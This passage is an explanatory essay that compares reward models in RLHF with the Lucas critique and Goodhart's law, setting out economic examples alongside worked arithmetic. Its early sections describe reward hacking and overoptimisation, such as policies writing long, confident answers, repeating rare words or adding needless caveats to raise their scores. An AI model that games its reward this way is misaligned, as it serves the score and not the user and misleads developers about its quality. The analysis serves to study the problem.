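# The Lucas Critique and Reward Models: Why Learned Rewards Fail Under Optimisation

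## Reward models and the policies trained on them

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgements, most often choices between two answers to the same question, and then train the system to write answers that score highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. Its well-known weakness is that with enough training the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Robert Lucas described a similar problem in economics in 1976, when he argued that relationships fitted to past data tend to fail when a government tries to exploit them. His argument, the Lucas critique, changed how economists build models for advising governments. Nobody seems to have worked out the comparison in full, and the relevant work is spread across separate literatures.

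### From raters' choices to a trained assistant

A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with something other than an answer, so developers building a question-answering assistant first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. The result is the starting policy. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question.

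Next, people called raters compare the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. These two answers came from different models, but in the sequence described here the starting policy writes both, so the raters see only the kind of answer it tends to write.

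Liu and colleagues give two reasons to ask people for comparisons. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate.

A choice between two answers is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

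P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 0. The difference is 2, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the Ramaphosa answer about 88 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices across all the comparisons as probable as possible.

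The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same, so developers can't learn whether an answer is good in any absolute sense, however many comparisons they collect. They learn only whether it scores higher than another answer to the same question, and by how much on the formula's scale.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of features, often several thousand, that the network computes from the question and the answer. The model can therefore score any text, including answers unlike any that raters saw. Training depends on this because the new policy will write answers that nobody has compared.

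In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, x is a question, y is an answer that π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over questions and answers. The second term penalises the new policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the starting policy. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over answers that π writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

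A small example shows how the score and the penalty trade off. The only possible answers are the two about South Africa. The Ramaphosa answer scores 2, the Zuma answer scores 0, and the starting policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time. With τ = 1, the best new policy gives it about 65% of the time, which raises the average score from 0.4 to 1.3 and incurs a penalty of 0.47. Giving it every time would raise the score to 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, leaving a total of 0.39, slightly below the starting 0.4. With τ = 0.1, the best policy gives the Zuma answer only about once in 120 million tries, so under a weak penalty even a modest difference in score can dominate the policy's behaviour.

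That is harmless if the score is right. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. But the penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for a shift toward better answers as for an equal shift toward answers that merely score well.

### Learned scores and automatic checks

Developers in 2026 rarely train on raters' preferences alone, and they use automatic checks where a computer can verify the answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage for the larger of the two models that sends each sample to either an automatic verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. For competitive programming, NVIDIA compiles the model's C++ code and runs it against tests, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. For conversation, it trains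 a separate copy of the model, mostly on human preferences, then transfers that copy's behaviour, along with that of other specialist models, into the final system.

Automatic checks alone have not been enough. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards. The model became good at reasoning, but its language was poor and it mixed languages within its answers. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company kept the automatic rewards for the early stages and added human preferences towards the end. The South African question shows why both are useful. A program can check the president's name against a reference, but only a person, or a model of a person's judgement, can judge whether the advice to look at a recent source helps or irritates.

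Reward models have changed too. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is a reasoning model that estimates how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer, though its developers still train it on preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and reports dropping reward models that output a single number. The policy instead judges its own answers using rubrics (lists of explicit criteria), and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer together, with only a small set of human annotations. Rubrics extend this sort of training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

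So raters' comparisons now make up a smaller share of the training signal than before, and some of what follows applies less to a coding agent than to a chatbot. But automatic checks can also fail under optimisation. One experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a toy task in which a language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a stated rule. The verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with that pair right and the other ten digits wrong earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not favour the correct answer.

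### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is behaviour of that kind, which earns a high score in a way the designers did not want. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the reward-model score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The true reward is whatever the designers want the policy to achieve. For the assistant, we take this to be the user's welfare, meaning how much good the answer does the person who asked. A rater's choice is evidence of the user's welfare but not a direct measure of it.

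*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes two typical hacks. Models learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or they repeat rare words that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model. Lambert also separates overoptimisation from overfitting, the more familiar fault in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning the score, even on new questions, but a higher score no longer means that it is closer to the goal.

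The assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the starting policy's answers that included a caveat about changing facts tended to be more careful, so raters usually preferred them. A reward model could learn to treat the caveat as a sign of quality. The new policy then learns to add it to every answer, even one about a fixed fact such as the boiling point of water, and the caveat becomes a poor indicator of quality.

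Lambert traces the general idea to Goodhart's law, which is often known through a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original version was more specific and closer to the subject here.

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recounts how the Bank of England, where he worked, asked him around 1970 to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. He and a colleague found a fairly stable relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on lending, which it did in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could keep money growth in check. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch.

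*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper by Hacche, fitted equations of this type to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and compared their forecasts with what happened in the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and eight of those misses were statistically significant. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had only two significant misses.

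Hacche allowed that the equations might have been wrong from the start, but he thought the reform was the main cause. Banks that had not previously competed for large deposits began to bid for them, which gave companies a new reason to hold money in that form. The equations explained companies' behaviour better once he added the interest rate on these deposits. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown to the change of regime.

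Goodhart noticed that, in several countries, the relation that broke down most was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he joked in a footnote that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique.

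Goodhart's law in this first sense is about a relation between quantities, and it does not require anyone to cheat. British companies moved their cash to get a better rate, not to game a target. For a reward model, the regularity is between the features of an answer and what raters think of it, and training a policy on the score uses that regularity for control.

### Two fields, two meanings of "policy"

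Hacche called his equation a reduced-form equation. Economists use the term for an equation that summarises how variables moved together under given conditions, such as money, incomes and interest rates in the Britain of the 1960s. A structural model is meant to represent what produces those movements, in this case what a company wants from its cash and what else it could do with it. Economists hope that these wants stay the same when the rules change, so that the model still works afterwards.

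Economics and machine learning use the word "policy" differently, which can cause confusion. Rawat (2026) compares the two uses in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. To economists, a policy is a rule that public authorities impose, for example on how much tax people pay, and evaluating it means asking how people will respond when the rule changes. In machine learning, a policy is the system's own decision rule, and evaluating it means computing its expected reward, usually with its environment held fixed. From here on, "policy" alone has the machine learning meaning, and "government policy" has the economic one.

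Economists learned to ask whether the environment stays the same when a policy changes, a question that the machine-learning use of "policy" tends to leave out. Raters compared answers written by the starting policy. By the end of training, a different policy writes the answers, but the same reward model still scores them. The problem is to determine when a relation learned under one policy still holds under another.

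## The Lucas critique, step by step

By the early 1970s, governments and central banks relied on large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices. Economists used these models to forecast the next few quarters and to compare government policies that nobody had tried, so it mattered in practice whether the fitted relations would survive a change in policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted the first use and rejected the second. Sargent, in *Critique and consequence* (2024), dates the first presentation of the argument to a conference in the spring of 1973. The oil shock came months later, in October, so the critique did not begin as an explanation of the high inflation and unemployment that followed the shock.

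The Lucas critique grew out of a dispute over the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The big macroeconomic models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued on theoretical grounds that it could not, because people would come to expect the higher inflation and allow for it. Lucas agreed with them and set out to find what was wrong with the way economists used the models.

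### The framework and the argument against it

Lucas wrote the standard approach as one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, including incomes and prices. x is whatever comes from outside the model, including taxes and other government policy instruments, and ε is a set of random shocks. F is the form of the equations, which economists choose in advance. θ is the list of numbers they estimate from data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. The approach assumes that θ is fixed.

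To evaluate a government policy, an economist writes down a future path for x, say a tax cut starting next year, keeps θ at its estimated value and runs the equations forward. To compare it with another policy, the economist repeats this with a different path for x.

Lucas was not complaining that economists had estimated θ badly. Suppose they knew F and θ exactly. His claim is that the true θ after a change in government policy would differ from the true θ before it, so more data from the old conditions would not help. The argument runs as follows:

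1. The equations in F summarise people's decision rules, such as how households decide what to spend and how firms decide what to invest.
2. Those rules are people's best responses to the conditions they expect, including future incomes, taxes and prices.
3. A change in government policy changes those conditions, and people's expectations change accordingly.
4. Therefore people change their decision rules, and θ changes with government policy.

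An economist who varies x while keeping θ fixed has to assume that people's views about the future stay the same however much the future itself changes. Lucas called this an extreme assumption. He credited earlier econometricians, including Jacob Marschak, with anticipating most of his points, and he added a set of worked cases in which θ changes.

### A consumer whose income changes

His clearest case is consumption. In Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share, k, of their permanent income, which is roughly the income they can count on over the long run. Actual income is permanent income plus a transitory part, such as a bonus or a bad month. An economist who observes only total income and spending, and fits a straight line to them, will find that spending rises with income at the rate

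k · Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(transitory))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. Take k = 0.9, a permanent variance of 4 and a transitory variance of 1. The fitted response is 0.9 × 4/5, or 0.72. Now suppose the government starts making irregular one-off payments and charges that raise the transitory variance to 4. The fitted response drops to 0.9 × 4/8, or 0.45. People still want to spend 90% of their permanent income, but an economist who relies on the old 0.72 will badly overstate the effect of an ordinary rise in income.

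This example can be read in two ways, which Lucas does not separate. If households can tell a windfall from a raise, their decision rule has not changed, and the fitted number fell only because the mix of income changes is different. If they can't tell, they have to guess how much of any change will last. The best guess uses the same ratio of variances, so their own response to an extra dollar falls from 0.72 to 0.45. The data look alike in both cases. The distinction matters for reward models because raters may judge exactly as they did before while the answers they see change.

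Lucas then makes the expectations explicit. He defines permanent income as the constant income that would be worth as much to the consumer as the stream she expects:

permanent income = (1 − β) × [y(t) + β·E y(t+1) + β²·E y(t+2) + …]

Here y(t) is now one consumer's income, E marks an expectation, and β, a number just below 1, measures how much she values income one period later relative to current income. To use this definition, we also have to specify how she forecasts her income.

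For this, Lucas used rational expectations, a hypothesis Muth proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). It holds that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the correct economic theory, given the same information. Muth argued that if a theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit from knowing it until firms' expectations caught up. He noted that the hypothesis does not require businesspeople to solve equations, predict perfectly or agree with one another.

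Muth had also worked out the best forecast for a particular kind of income, one that drifts through lasting changes and also has transitory noise on top. The best forecast for every future period is the same weighted average of present and past income, with each weight λ times the one after it in time. In the definition of permanent income, today's income has weight 1 − β and all future periods together have weight β. Putting Muth's forecast in for the future therefore gives

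c(t) = k(1 − β)·y(t) + kβ(1 − λ)·[y(t) + λ·y(t−1) + λ²·y(t−2) + …] + noise

where c is spending. An economist who had never heard of permanent income could arrive at this equation by trial and error, and it would fit very well.

Next, the government announces a permanent supplement of 1 per period. The consumer's permanent income rises by 1, so she immediately spends k more, which is 0.90. The economist forecasts her spending by adding the supplement to income in the fitted equation. The coefficients on current income add up to k(1 − β) + kβ(1 − λ) = k(1 − βλ). With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.7, the forecast increase is 0.9 × (1 − 0.665), or 0.30, a third of the actual increase. Taylor (2013), in the lecture *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, derives the same two expressions. The forecast is too low because the old equation treats the supplement like any other unexplained rise in income, most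 of which had turned out to be temporary.

As the supplement continues, the forecast catches up, reaching 0.48 in the second period, 0.61 in the third and 0.88 in the tenth. Lucas shows that the error can also be permanent. If the supplement grows by 2% each period and the consumer knows it, his formulas put the old equation's long-run forecast at about 59% of the true response.

In both cases the equation fails because the consumer knows something that past incomes don't reveal, even though λ has not changed. A government can also change λ, for example by paying random supplements that average zero and double the transitory variance. By Muth's formula, λ then rises from 0.70 to about 0.78, and the first-period coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.24. (Lucas writes that λ falls in this case, but the formula in his footnote makes it rise. A rise makes sense, because noisier income gives people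 a reason to average over a longer past.) Only k and β, which describe the consumer's tastes, stay the same throughout. Economists call such quantities deep parameters, on the assumption that government policy does not change them.

There is some evidence that real consumers treat lasting and temporary income differently. Taylor modelled monthly US consumer spending from January 2000 to October 2008, which includes the one-off tax rebates of 2008. An extra dollar of ordinary disposable income was associated with about 21 cents of extra spending in the same month, and an extra dollar of rebate with about 5 cents. This fits Friedman's theory, but the evidence comes from one episode and the margins of error are wide. The gap also shrinks to 19 cents against 8 when Taylor allows for the price of oil.

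### A tax credit and the Phillips curve

Lucas's investment example uses Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's estimates of how firms respond to tax credits for buying equipment. Their method treats every tax change as permanent, but governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring purchases forward during a slump.

Suppose a machine costs 1, finance costs 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year, the rates Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson. Ignoring tax on profits, a year's use of the machine costs the firm 0.29. A permanent 10% credit lowers that to 0.261. The saving is small because the credit also lowers the resale value of used machines, since buyers can get a new one at the reduced price.

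Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, with gaps averaging five years. A firm that buys while the credit is on pays 0.90 and, a year later, owns a used machine priced as if the credit had never existed. Its cost for the year is 0.176. In a year without the credit, the cost is 0.307, slightly above 0.29, because the credit might return and push down resale values. Switching the credit on cuts the cost by 0.131, compared with 0.029 for the permanent credit.

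Desired investment in this model moves in proportion to that cost, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method forecasts. In the extreme case, where firms always expect the credit to come and go immediately, the ratio is about 7. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

For the Phillips curve, he imagined suppliers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for the product has gone up or all prices have. They treat the rise as partly real and produce more. Averaged over the economy, this gives

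output = trend + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where s measures how strongly suppliers respond. Say s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, which is also what people expect. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who collects data over such years sees a stable relation in which each extra point of inflation brings half a point of output. The government decides to run 4% inflation every year. The fitted equation implies that output will stay 1% above trend, but once suppliers expect 4%, output is back at trend and only the inflation remains.

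The slope can also change. If general inflation becomes more volatile, suppliers have reason to attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and s shrinks. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, notes that Lucas made this link between the slope and the variability of demand in a 1973 cross-country test.

Economists had tried to test Friedman and Phelps's theory on existing data by adding past inflation to the equation and checking whether the trade-off disappeared in the long run. Vansteenberghe recounts that Robert Gordon did this in 1970. If people fully allowed for expected inflation, the relevant coefficients should have summed to 1. Gordon got 0.45, which he read as support for a lasting trade-off. The next year, Thomas Sargent showed that the test assumed a particular way of forming expectations. Lucas makes the same point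 with a case in which a fraction of each year's inflation carries over into the next. If that fraction is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the usual calculation gives a long-run gain of 0.2 points of output per point of inflation, but the actual gain from permanently higher inflation is zero. In this setup, Gordon's approach could not have settled the question, however carefully he analysed the old data.

### Good forecasts and bad policy advice

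In the standard framework, a good forecasting record was a reason to trust a model's evaluations of government policy, because with θ fixed, the same well-estimated parameters produce both the forecasts and the evaluations. Lucas agreed that the big models forecast well, so he had to explain how they could still be worthless for comparing policies.

Part of his answer was that forecasters did not behave as though θ were fixed. Under a fixed θ, more data should always help, and data from unusual times should help most. Yet forecasters rarely used the figures for 1929 to 1946, which were readily available and covered the Depression and the war. They often refitted their equations, and were revising the wage and price equations as he wrote. They also made corrections by hand; for example, if an equation had been predicting too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term by the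 average error. Lucas credits these corrections with making the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, one of the leading models of the time, better than those from its published equations.

He didn't object to any of this. A forecaster whose equation is drifting off course would be foolish to leave it alone. But he thought that a different model described the practice better, one that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed, in which θ takes a small random step each period:

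θ(t+1) = θ(t) + random step

Suppose θ typically moves by 0.02 each quarter. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating θ will be only slightly off next quarter. After 100 quarters without an update, the typical error from the accumulated steps is 0.2, ten times as large, and it keeps growing without limit. A model can therefore produce excellent short-term forecasts even when its long-run simulations contain no information.

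The refitting is weaker evidence for the critique itself. It shows that θ, or at least the best estimate of it, kept changing, but not that government policy caused the change. New technology would have the same effect, as Lucas says in a footnote, and so would an equation that left out something important. He also considered whether the models were just new and economists were still searching for the right fixed values, though he didn't believe it.

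In the consumption example, the fitted equation forecasts almost as well as any method could, as long as income behaves as it always has. It would forecast just as well if the consumer spent 30 cents of each new dollar out of habit, whatever its source. This habitual consumer differs from the one in the example only in how they respond when the government announces a permanent supplement, and the data contain no such announcement.

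Short-term forecasts are not always safe either. When a government introduces an income tax surcharge and says it is temporary, people have no reason to cut their spending in line with their reduced income, so θ jumps at once. More often θ changes slowly, and early results can mislead. Lucas observed that the Phillips curves of his day had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way but missed how it worsened the trade-off.

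### Where the premises can fail

Most of F summarises decision rules, as the argument assumes, but some parts describe technology, such as how much a factory can produce with given equipment. A change in tax or monetary policy need not affect those parts. Lucas's argument covers only the parts of θ that depend on what people expect, so it doesn't support his claim that any change in policy will alter the structure of a model.

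It is easy to accept in general that people respond to the conditions they expect, and the argument does not need everyone to have rational expectations in Muth's full sense. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues), a history of the replies from Keynesian economists, notes that people need only take the government's decisions into account. It quotes Sargent's comparison with football, where players would change how they play if the offside rule changed. Assuming rational expectations adds a way to calculate the size of the response.

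Muth gives an example in which the coefficient can be calculated. Growers of a crop that can't be stored have to choose how much to plant before they know the price. If supply varies only because of each season's weather, last season's price doesn't help predict the next, so they should ignore it. If every disturbance to supply is permanent, they should use a weighted average of past prices. Last season's price gets a weight of two-thirds when buyers respond to price twice as strongly as growers do. An economist studying the same sensible growers would therefore estimate a coefficient on last season's price of zero in the first setting and two-thirds in the second. If the growers always planted by habit, the coefficient would not change and the critique would not apply to them.

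The premise that a new government policy changes what people expect is less secure, because people have to notice the policy. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) says that the critique depends on whether people see an intervention as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a reason to change their decision rules. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies this to a central bank that uses a series of surprises to hold interest rates on a chosen path. People would notice that the surprises were no longer random, revise their beliefs about the bank and stop responding as they had in the past. If the surprises are small enough, people may take a long time to notice.

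Lucas saw that this limited his own proposal. He wanted economists to treat government policy as a rule, meaning a stated way of setting taxes or money growth in response to economic conditions, and to estimate how θ depends on the rule. That can work if people know and understand the rule. If the government changes course without saying so, people find out gradually, perhaps mistaking the change for extra noise at first, and economists have no good way to predict how θ will move. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to tell them what rule they are following.

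A more awkward objection uses the critique against Lucas's own remedy. If people are as rational as Lucas and Sargent assume, they know that governments sometimes change their rules, and they will have allowed for it. Yet in Lucas and Sargent's method, people treat each rule as permanent. Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits this objection to Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon.

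Grossman illustrates the difference with students deciding whether to enrol in engineering. A higher cost today discourages them, while a higher expected cost next year encourages them to enrol now. Suppose each unit of cost today reduces enrolment by 10 and each unit of expected future cost raises it by 6. If the cost had always been one unit higher, enrolment would always have been 4 lower. Now suppose the cost rises by one unit, and students know from experience that only half of any increase lasts into the next year. They expect next year's cost to be half a unit higher, so enrolment falls by 10 − 3, or 7, as some of them wait. The figure of 4 is therefore the wrong forecast for this change, although it correctly describes a world that always had the higher cost.

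Grossman reports that Sargent acknowledged the contradiction. Sargent defended the method anyway, because a model that also predicts every change of rule leaves the government with no free choice for an economist to advise on. Lucas had nearly raised the problem in his tax credit example. He warned that his figure measured the effect of turning on the credit when firms were already used to it coming and going, not the effect of introducing such a system for the first time.

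### How large are the shifts?

Lucas's 1976 paper does not estimate θ before and after an actual change in government policy. His ratios of 4.5 and 7 come from a model in which he chose the odds of the credit starting and stopping. They show that the shifts could be large under plausible assumptions, and he described them as order-of-magnitude calculations.

Lucas's critics objected that he had not shown how much the critique mattered in practice. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote the French economist Edmond Malinvaud, who accepted the reasoning but thought that the small illustrative models "showed no more than a possibility". Stanley Fischer similarly wrote that someone should have demonstrated the importance of the critique instead of asserting it. Lucas replied in a 1981 letter that there was a mountain of evidence, and Fischer answered that it consisted of examples. Two decades after Lucas's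 paper, Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles citing it and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique.

The two sides were closer on the principle than this suggests. Lucas and Sargent had written in 1979 that whether a given model is structural is an empirical question. In another letter to Fischer in 1982, which Goutsmedt and colleagues also quote, Lucas separated two issues that had been confused in the argument: whether shifting parameters are a quantitatively serious problem for anyone using the standard models to evaluate government policy, and whether such shifts were the main reason those models had forecast so badly in the 1970s. Even if an oil shock explained the bad forecasts, the models would be no safer for choosing between policies.

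## What makes a relation structural

Lucas's argument means that economists need to know which relations will still hold when government policy changes. They call these relations structural. A relation is structural only with respect to a stated class of interventions (deliberate changes to some part of a system, such as a new tax) under which it stays the same. For example, an equation can hold when the government changes the tax rate but fail when it fixes prices.

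### Prediction, control and autonomy

The idea is older than Lucas. In 1936 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch and the statistician Jerzy Neyman discussed regression by passing notes across a table. *Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) reproduces the notes, in which Frisch lists problems of prediction separately from "problems of structure (problems of control)". One example was a government that promotes artificial manure and wants to know how much the manure adds to farm output. Neyman pointed out that farmers who use more artificial manure may use less farmyard manure, so that the total hardly changes.

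Suppose a unit of artificial manure adds 3 to a farm's output, a unit of farmyard manure adds 2, and farmers always swap them one for one. A farm with one more unit of artificial manure then uses one less unit of farmyard manure, so it produces only 1 more. As long as farmers keep swapping, that figure is right for predicting output from artificial manure. But if the government gives every farm an extra unit of artificial manure on top of what it already uses, each farm's output rises by 3.

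Two years later, Frisch's memorandum *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938) discussed Jan Tinbergen's attempt to test theories of the business cycle by fitting equations to data. Frisch called the work perhaps the most important advance in the field for years, but said it did not test the theories, because Tinbergen had more or less assumed that fitted relations were the same kind of thing as theoretical ones.

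Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked for Frisch, took the term "autonomy" from this memorandum and developed it. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) compares economic relations to the workings of a car. Someone could test a car on a flat, dry road and find out exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the pedal. This relation might be good enough to drive by, but it has little autonomy because it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

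His formal definition starts with the set Ω of all the structures, or complete systems of relations, that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. Some of these structures contain a given relation A. The larger that subset is compared with Ω, the more autonomous A is. "Larger" can mean more important or more credible, so A's degree of autonomy depends on which changes an economist thinks worth considering.

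This makes autonomy different from a good track record. A relation with very little autonomy can last for decades if nobody disturbs the things it depends on. Haavelmo uses a model of banks, savers and firms to show how badly such a relation can mislead. In this model, a "normal" interest rate keeps lending equal to saving. Below that rate, lending exceeds saving and prices rise. Banks that want to protect their reserves then raise the rate.

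For example, suppose that when the interest rate is one point below normal, lending exceeds saving by 2, prices rise by 2 a year and banks raise the rate by one point a year. An economist would see prices rise by 2 for each one-point rise in the interest rate, and might conclude that higher rates push prices up. But if the banks abandoned their usual practice and held the rate one point above normal, prices would fall by 2 a year. The observed relation depends on what the banks were doing as well as on how firms and savers behave. Haavelmo calls a relation made by combining others in this way confluent, and it can never have more autonomy than the relations it came from.

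An equation's form does not show whether it is autonomous or confluent. Haavelmo gives two equations for excess lending that look identical, but one is autonomous and holds for any path of interest rates, while the other is confluent and holds only while everything follows a particular trend. An economist has to know something about banks and firms to tell them apart, and Haavelmo called the construction of autonomous relations an art.

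### One equation, several interventions

Haavelmo's degrees of autonomy became a definition that economists could apply case by case. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, says the clearest statement of this definition is in a 1962 paper by Leonid Hurwicz. In this original usage, a relation is structural if it is invariant to a class of government policies. Economists can use such a relation to make valid forecasts for policies in that class, but its invariance does not justify forecasts for policies outside it.

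A small market shows why the class matters. Buyers want 100 − 2P units of a good when they pay the price P, and sellers offer 2S − 20 units when they receive S. The government takes a tax of t on each unit, so S = P − t. Setting the two quantities equal gives a price of P = 30 + t/2 and sales of

Q = 40 − t

An economist could find this equation by comparing years with different taxes, or could use the demand curve, Q = 100 − 2P, which describes only the buyers. Whether either equation holds depends on what the government does next.

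| Intervention | Sales equation, Q = 40 − t | Demand curve, Q = 100 − 2P |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the tax from 4 to 10 | Holds: sales fall from 36 to 30 | Holds |
| Pay for new factories, so that sellers offer 20 more units at any price | Fails: sales are now 50 − t | Holds |
| Fix the buyers' price at 35 | Fails: sales are 30 at any tax up to 10 | Holds |
| Announce that the tax will end next month | Fails: buyers wait | Fails: buyers wait |

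The demand curve holds under more of these interventions, but it isn't structural for all of them. The announcement changes what buyers expect, as in Lucas's examples, so they buy less at today's price than the curve implies. More generally, Mouchart and Orsi (2015) state in *Building a Structural Model* that a relationship can be invariant under one set of interventions and not under another.

### Causal, theoretical, invariant, identified

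Economists often use "structural" as if it also meant causal, derived from theory or identified from data. A relation can have any of these properties without being invariant to the change being considered.

In the market above, a higher tax causes lower sales, so Q = 40 − t is causal, but it fails once the government fixes the price. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) explains that structural and reduced-form equations can both give causal effects but differ in what they hold constant. The sales equation lets the price adjust to the tax, while the demand curve gives buyers' response to a price with everything else about them held fixed.

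A relation can also be invariant without being causal. Two thermometers on the same wall show the same temperature whatever the weather, so anyone can predict one reading from the other. Neither affects the other, and their readings diverge if someone warms one of them by hand.

Deriving a relation from theory does not guarantee that it is structural. Haavelmo correctly derived his misleading relation between prices and interest rates from a model. There is some disagreement about whether theory should be part of the definition at all. Mouchart and Orsi require a structural relation to agree with what is known about the field and to be stable under a large class of changes. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, requires only that economists estimate features they assume to be invariant to the change of interest. He says these need not be the deepest features anyone can think of,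 and even a simple randomised trial counts as structural estimation under his definition.

Haile's view is closer to Hurwicz's, and it separates the definition from the evidence. Theory matters because past data can't directly show what an untried intervention will do. A good account of why buyers behave as they do gives some reason to expect their demand curve to stay the same under the intervention.

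In economics, a quantity is identified if, given the assumptions of a model, unlimited data would single out one value for it. Suppose the tax in the example is always zero and nothing else changes. The price is then always 30 and sales are always 40. Infinitely many demand curves pass through that point, and more data collected under the same conditions would not show which one is correct.

If the tax instead takes the values 0, 2 and 4, the price goes from 30 to 31 to 32 and sales go from 40 to 38 to 36. Each point lies on the demand curve, which therefore has a slope of −2. Heckman expresses the slope as the effect of the tax on sales, −1, divided by its effect on the price, 0.5. The calculation assumes that the tax affects buyers only through the price they pay. Without that assumption, the same data would fit other demand curves.

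So an invariant relation may not be identified. The reverse is also common. Enough test drives will identify Haavelmo's relation between pedal and speed, but they won't make it any more autonomous.

An exchange between Haavelmo and the Swedish statistician Herman Wold shows how easy it is to confuse the part of a relation that we can see in data with the part that lasts when the economic regime changes. In the proceedings of the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggests that a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may carry over from one regime to the next. Wold replies that he can't see what the right-hand side of an equation such as y = βx could be except that expected value.

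Suppose the tax in the market example is zero, and demand and supply both shift at random from month to month, independently of each other. When the supply shifts have three times the variance of the demand shifts, the line that best predicts sales from price has a slope of −1. If the government then steadies supply until the variances are equal, the best line becomes flat. In both cases, a price rise imposed from outside would make buyers cut their purchases by 2 units per unit of price. This −2 is Haavelmo's lasting parameter, while the slope of Wold's expected value goes from −1 to 0 although nothing about the buyers has changed.

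### How "reduced form" changed its meaning

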